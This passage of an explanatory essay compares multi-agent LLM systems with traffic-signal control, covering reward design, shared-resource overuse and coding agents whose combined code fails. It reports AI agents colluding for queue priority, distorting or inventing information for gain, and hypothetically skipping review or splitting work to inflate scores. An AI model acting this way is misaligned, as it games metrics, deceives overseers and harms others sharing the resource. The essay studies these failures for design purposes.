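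The premise about scores may hold even when one organisation owns all its agents and can score them however it likes. A city owns all its signals, and engineers still use local rewards because local results are easier to measure and attribute. In other cases, nobody controls all the scores. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service with limited capacity that many people's AI assistants use. Each assistant can help its own user by sending more requests, but if too many do this, the service slows down for everyone.

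*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies such failures by the agents' goals. Agents that share a goal but fail to achieve it are miscoordinating, and difficulty with credit assignment is one reason this happens. Agents with different goals are in conflict, in the paper's broad sense, if another outcome would make some of them better off and none worse off. Hammond and colleagues expect more capable AI to reduce miscoordination but warn that it could make conflict worse. By this classification, scoring each agent on its own task can create conflict between agents with the same owner, while a shared score would replace that conflict with a credit-assignment problem.

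It is less clear that optimisation will exploit the omission. A learned signal controller is trained only on its reward, whereas a language model has general training and can follow an instruction to be considerate. It may never be trained on the score the organisation uses. But selecting agents by that score can have a similar effect to training on it. Willis and colleagues had three language models write selfish and cooperative strategies for simple games, then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever setup earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the total payoff was low. An organisation that keeps copying its highest-scoring agents would apply similar pressure.

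Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that when several agents competed for cheap computing time and could pay to move up the queue, two of them sometimes gave each other priority and delayed the rest. In these and other experiments, warnings to behave fairly often didn't work as long as unfair behaviour benefited the agents and nothing in the system prevented it.

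### Five agents and one review queue

Suppose five coding agents share human reviewers who have ten hours a day in total. Each agent can either work quickly and submit ten changes that each take 30 minutes to review, or test its work first and submit eight that each take 15 minutes. The organisation wants as many approved changes as possible. If the reviewers run out of time, they review the same share of each agent's changes and leave the rest in the queue.

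If all five agents test their work, they submit 40 changes, which take exactly ten hours to review. If all five work quickly, they submit 50 changes that would take 25 hours, so the reviewers approve only 20. If just one works quickly, the 42 changes would take 13 hours, and the reviewers approve 42 × 10/13 = 32.3 on average.

The table shows what one agent earns for each choice. The difference reward uses "submit nothing" as the default action.

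| Score | Others test: agent works quickly | Others test: agent tests | Others work quickly: agent works quickly | Others work quickly: agent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own changes submitted | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Own changes approved | 7.7 | 8 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Own changes submitted − review queue | 0.3 | 8 | −20 | −18.2 |
| All changes approved (shared score) | 32.3 | 40 | 20 | 21.8 |
| Difference reward | 0.3 | 8 | 0 | 1.8 |

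If the organisation counts submitted changes as completed tasks, every agent works quickly, and the number of approvals falls to half of what it could be. Counting only approved changes leads an agent to test its work only if the others already do. If the others work quickly, an agent does better by doing the same, because its extra submissions take up more of the reviewers' time. A team whose agents start out working quickly would therefore continue to do so.

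The other three scores favour testing whatever the other agents do. Subtracting the queue works because every submitted change is either approved or still waiting:

own submissions − queue = own submissions − (all submissions − approvals) = approvals − others' submissions

An agent can't change how much the others submit, so its score rises only if total approvals rise.

This score and the shared score still depend heavily on what the other agents do. The difference reward depends on that much less, so it is easier to learn from when there are many agents.

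If there were only two agents, the reviewers could handle all the work even if both agents worked quickly, and all five scores would correctly favour speed. The fault in the original score causes harm only when reviewers' time is scarce.

A quota would also work. If each agent gets two hours of review a day, it gets four approvals by working quickly and eight by testing, regardless of what the other agents do. Rewarding each agent for its own approvals is then good enough. The quota has to limit review time, because a limit of eight changes per agent would still allow 20 hours of review. A quota can waste review time if an agent has nothing to submit and nobody reassigns its hours.

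Real projects already use cruder limits. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* describes how the project behind Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from contributors no maintainer has vouched for. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that share a daily pool of credits for an online service. It notes that people have used monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated violations to keep shared resources from collapsing.

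### Overloading a resource without benefiting from it

Agents can also overload a resource when doing so isn't in their own interest. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job and a choice between two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs per round, and server B could process two. Each agent had to finish its job before a deadline.

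In one test, the agents could see how many requests each server had received. All 16 first chose server A. The ten that A rejected switched to server B, which accepted two, and the remaining eight went back to A. The jobs took four rounds, although the servers could have processed them in two. The jobs finished sooner when the researchers hid the request counts.

In another test, A had recovered from a failure and nine jobs remained for the final round. In all 24 runs where the nine agents, running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, learned that a request to A had succeeded and knew that a recovery would last, every agent chose A. A completed six jobs and B completed none. An agent had a 6/9 chance of success at A with the other eight there, but would certainly have succeeded at B. A shared score wouldn't necessarily solve this, because identical agents with identical information can still make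 the same choice.

All five models in the study left some capacity unused. With two of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, giving each agent a different number spread requests across the servers and increased the number of completed jobs. The agents were not told how to use the numbers. Traffic signals are less prone to this crowding because each one observes different traffic.

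In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested agents sharing a resource they could use up. Four copies of a language model each managed one electricity user for 24 rounds. After using its own stored energy, each user still needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a round from a shared reserve, so together they needed 11 kWh a round. The reserve could hold 60 kWh and refilled fastest when half full. Each agent had instructions to maintain its own service and a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone. The agents couldn't communicate.

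The reserve stayed close to half full or above when it could refill by at least 11 kWh a round, but the agents almost emptied it in 29 of 30 runs when it could refill by only 9.17 kWh. To avoid this, each agent needed to save only about half a kilowatt-hour a round, for example by switching off flexible demand. More than 93% of the resulting shortfall came in the second half of the runs, so the agents mostly harmed their own later service.

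A selfish score alone doesn't explain this failure. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what self-interested agents would do if they optimised properly. With a discount factor of 0.95, which by a common rule of thumb means looking about 20 rounds ahead, these agents preserved the reserve. With 0.90, or about ten rounds, they drained it about as much as the language models did. The calculation considers only simple, fixed policies, but it suggests the models were too short-sighted to serve even their own goals. More reasoning helped only one of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for which the reserve's average shortfall from the half-full level fell from 46% to 10%.

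Hammond and colleagues describe an earlier test, GovSim, in which groups of agents shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 language models tested, all now old, kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that scarcity can determine whether more sophisticated agents do better. Varied models that adapted to their results overloaded a resource more often than simple ones did when it had room for fewer than about half the agents, and less often when it had more room. But the seven agents in Johnson's main experiment ran very small models, including GPT-2, so the result may not apply to current models.

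### Coding agents that pass their own tests and fail together

Mediratta and colleagues gave pairs of coding agents separate tasks in the same code base. Some pairs of tasks conflicted, because each required changing the same code in a different way. Others required the agents to agree on an interface, such as the format in which one function passes data to another. A pair counted as solved only if the combined code satisfied both tasks. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8:

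| Arrangement | Conflicting tasks | Tasks with a shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does both tasks | 62% | 86% |
| One agent works after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Parallel, told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Parallel, with free-form messages | 20% | 63% |

In 58% of the failures on conflicting tasks across the parallel arrangements, each agent's code passed its own tests but no way of combining the two worked. This resembles a network where each traffic signal earns a high local reward while overall traffic slows. But neither agent gained by harming the other's work, so the result is better evidence that the agents lacked information than that they had bad incentives. When agents with a message channel also received each other's full instructions, they solved 56% of the conflicting pairs.

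Having agents work in turn cost about the same as having them work in parallel, but it doesn't scale well, since the last of 100 agents would have to wait for the other 99. Showing agents the history of earlier edits made them more likely to overwrite those edits, apparently because they mistook them for a failed attempt at their own task.

Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks that interact, so their results don't show how often such failures occur in practice. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, tested 417 pairs of real pull requests from Django, a widely used web framework. Only one of 834 runs produced combined code that failed a test each part had passed alone. On tasks that the researchers built around real Django functions, this happened in 97% of runs.

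The low figure probably understates the problem. The real pull requests had already been through human review, which may have removed conflicts, and the rate before review is unknown. The researchers also excluded pairs that edited the same lines in incompatible ways, which made up about 36% of the candidates in one representative batch.

### Where the analogy breaks

Researchers can sometimes replay what software agents did, which is an advantage over traffic signals. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, record everything that each agent in a team reads. They can then return to any point, replace one message with an alternative, and run the rest of the team again. With four runs per alternative, the method's ranking of the alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 runs. A trained critic, like the one in COMA, reached only 0.29.

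This works only if the record includes everything that affects what happens next. In the review example, nobody can restore a reviewer's memory and energy to repeat the day, so the organisation would have to estimate the difference reward from a model of the queue, as with traffic. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) also notes that replaying long outputs takes a lot of computation.

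The choice of default in a difference reward matters too. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents cover different regions of a medical image and another combines their findings. A difference reward that removed one agent's output did slightly worse than a shared reward. This is probably because the combining agent then received an incomplete input unlike its usual ones, so the reward also measured how well that agent handled incomplete inputs. Replacing the output instead of removing it avoids this.

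Traffic is easier to manage in other respects, because vehicles are easy to count and don't disappear between one queue and the next. Max-pressure control and the score that subtracts the review queue both depend on this. Suppose one of the five agents works quickly and merges its ten changes without review, while the others test their work. The review queue is empty, so this agent scores 10 instead of the 8 it would get for testing. The shared score and the difference reward still favour testing if they count only changes that a reviewer has approved.

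Those scores have their own weakness, because an agent can raise every score in the table by splitting eight changes into 80 tiny ones, although the organisation gets the same work. A traffic signal can't inflate its count of cars in this way.

Engineers also know the road map, so they know which queues a signal can affect. With software agents, the connections depend on the tasks. Xia and colleagues give an example in which one agent makes a program store recent prices to look them up faster. Another adds a way to update many prices at once but doesn't know about the stored copies. The two changes merge without any warning, and the program still reports a price of 100 after the price has changed to 80. Nobody could have included the right neighbour in either agent's score without knowing about this connection in advance.

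Max-pressure control and neighbourhood rewards both need such a map. The guarantee that local choices add up also needs one, because it holds only if no agent's choice restricts what another can do at the same moment. Two agents that edit the same function violate this condition. A shared score needs no map, but with many agents it can become too noisy to learn from, as it did in the 196-signal experiment.

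Unlike signals, agents can also negotiate, which in principle gives them more ways to divide up work. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents that shared a fishery wrote rules as short programs and voted on them. When the fishery couldn't support all five, they readily proposed rules that would remove a member to save the rest, but almost never passed them. Negotiation can lead to collusion, which Hammond and colleagues treat as a separate kind of failure. For example, an agent that writes code and an agent that reviews it could both score well if the reviewer approved everything.

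Finally, a signal gets its neighbours' queues from detectors or simple counts, which may be wrong but not deliberately so. Huang and colleagues found that agents with private information sometimes left out, distorted or invented details to increase their own payoff. It would be risky for such agents to exchange forecasts, as Surtrac's signals do, or to use learned reward sharing if each agent reported its own reward. A quota on review time depends less on the agents' honesty, because the reviewers can measure their own hours.
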